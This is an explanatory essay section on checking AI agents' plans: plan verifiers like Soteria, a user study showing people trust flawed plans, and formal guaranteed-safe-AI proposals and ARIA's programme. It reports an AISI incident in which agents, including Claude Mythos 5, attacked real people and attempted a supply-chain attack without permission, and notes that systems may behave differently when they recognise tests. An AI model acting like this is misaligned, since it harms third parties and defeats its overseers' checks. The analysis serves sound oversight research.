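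The written expectations could still help a reviewer. A mismatch shows that events have left the branch the reviewer considered, so the agent could stop and ask for approval instead of replanning by itself. A match is weaker evidence because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, actions can turn out exactly as expected while the strategy is wrong or the damage irreversible. For example, an agent that expects to delete a particular file passes the check when that file is deleted, even if it was the wrong file.

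Another option is to verify each new plan automatically, as Soteria does, so that people review the rules once instead of reading every plan. But plans that are each acceptable can break a rule together. Suppose an airline allows one compensation payment per complaint, and an agent makes two plans in the same conversation, each with one payment. Both can pass because Soteria's verifier begins each check with an empty record of calls. Only the run-time monitor, which keeps the record of earlier calls, would stop the second payment.

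### How well people judge agents' plans

A company could instead ask the customer to approve each plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people online, who used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans. Some could approve or correct each action, while for the others the agent acted by itself.

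The table shows what percentage of the participants who could not edit a plan trusted it to give the right result. Where there are two percentages, one is for participants who approved each action and the other is for those who did not, in no particular order. The last column shows how often the agent got the task right without help.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without help |
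|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 80% and 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% and 89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% and 97% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 94% and 97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 84% and 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% in both | 6% |

Participants trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. At least 80% of participants still trusted that plan. Their trust in the credit card plan was more reasonable, since the agent usually succeeded despite the flaw.

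The trip to Japan shows a limit of plan review. The plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reading of the plan wouldn't have revealed this. When participants approved each action, the share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, though most participants still let the mistake through. Across all tasks, the agent got about a third of the results wrong even when it had a high-quality plan.

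Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. On a five-point scale, edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but they lowered the quality of all three plans that were already correct. For the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who did not approve each action, and from 89% to 82% among those who did. Editing and approving took more mental effort and did not make people better at telling when to trust the agent.

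He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and saw nothing to improve. Participants had little at stake, since they earned only five pence extra for each high-quality plan or correct result and did not risk their own money. The model is also old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice. These plans also had no branches, so reviewing a contingent plan would add the difficulty of reasoning about several cases.

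### Asking a model what it would do

When a plan leaves out a branch, a reviewer can ask the model what it would do there. Even a sensible answer may be a poor predictor of what the model does.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI models that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a program's users by tampering with the program itself.

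AISI investigated the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked no less often. When AISI asked the model separately about attacking, it often answered that this would be harmful, but that judgement did not predict what it did in the middle of a task.

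One incident under permissive conditions is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the planner's own answer about a missing branch. Running the branch in a simulation is a better test because the reviewer can see how the model acts there.

### Verifying general AI systems against a world model

Soteria's world model covers the tools of one company. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same idea to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. Each safety-critical system would come with a guarantee built from a world model, a mathematical safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

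They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently, and real conditions can change in ways that tests do not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, through ordinary tests and automated attacks, to level 9, which gives a sound limit on the probability of failure. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. They argue that level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that nobody understands. People would then need to trust only that program, the world model and the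 specification.

This would let people check plans from a planner more capable than they are without following its reasoning. It would help most where the world is simpler than the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much less complex than a strategy for playing it well. The checkers proof works for this reason, since its world model is defined by the rules of checkers, which anyone can state.

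Their examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is translating programs between programming languages, where the world model mainly describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is designing interventions to stabilise the climate, which requires a model of how the climate responds to each one.

### Objections to the proposal

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

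(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an error rate of one in 1,000, this guarantees 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, with a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the risk from errors in the model still accumulates across periods.

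They also reply that an AI system could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would show that accurate models are possible. This seems only partly right. A planner can succeed with a model that is accurate on the branches it intends to use, and can replan if events go differently. A verifier needs a model that is accurate, or at least cautious, on every branch that could do harm. People must also understand the verifier's model well enough to trust it, whereas a planner's own knowledge need not be in a form people can understand.

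Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true, but it is worth doing because other people can then challenge them. The proofs about ACAS X explicitly assumed that pilots follow the advice, so a reader can ask what happens if they don't.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to understand, and would itself amount to a very capable AI. They propose a world model that allows a range of human behaviour without assigning probabilities, and a verifier that checks that the system is safe for all behaviour in that range. ACAS X's safe regions treat a pilot's responses this way. The range is hard to choose. If it is too narrow, the proof won't cover some things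 people do, and if it is too wide, hardly any useful plan will pass.

The specification has a similar problem. It is fairly easy to specify that a robot must stay out of an area, but much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may no longer do so when a capable planner optimises against it, much as the upgrade to business class met the written condition for a cancellation.

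Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a precise statement of what a system should do, though that does not mean anyone has solved the problem of writing one. They suggest using AI to propose specifications and find cases where two of them differ. They also suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably will not make certain pathogens. Two years later, Dantas and colleagues still rank translating requirements into formal specifications among the field's most important open problems.

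### The proposal in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The programme originally planned to build mathematical tools, develop AI systems that could use them, and demonstrate the results in physical settings. In November 2025, ARIA decided not to invest in specialised AI systems, as ARIA (2025) explained in an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director. General-purpose models had improved so much faster than expected that ARIA thought it more useful to expand the tools for them.

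According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing safeguarded AI. In 2026 it also moved the main focus of its applications work to cybersecurity, from showing AI controlling real physical systems with numerical safety guarantees. Software is an easier place to start because much of the world model consists of programs whose rules are already written down.

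ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out a revised plan to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. The programme still aims for guarantees for AI in critical areas, but nobody has yet verified a general AI system against a general model of the world. One question ARIA now wants researchers to answer is how people and AI can work together to write and review the formal models, specifications and proofs.
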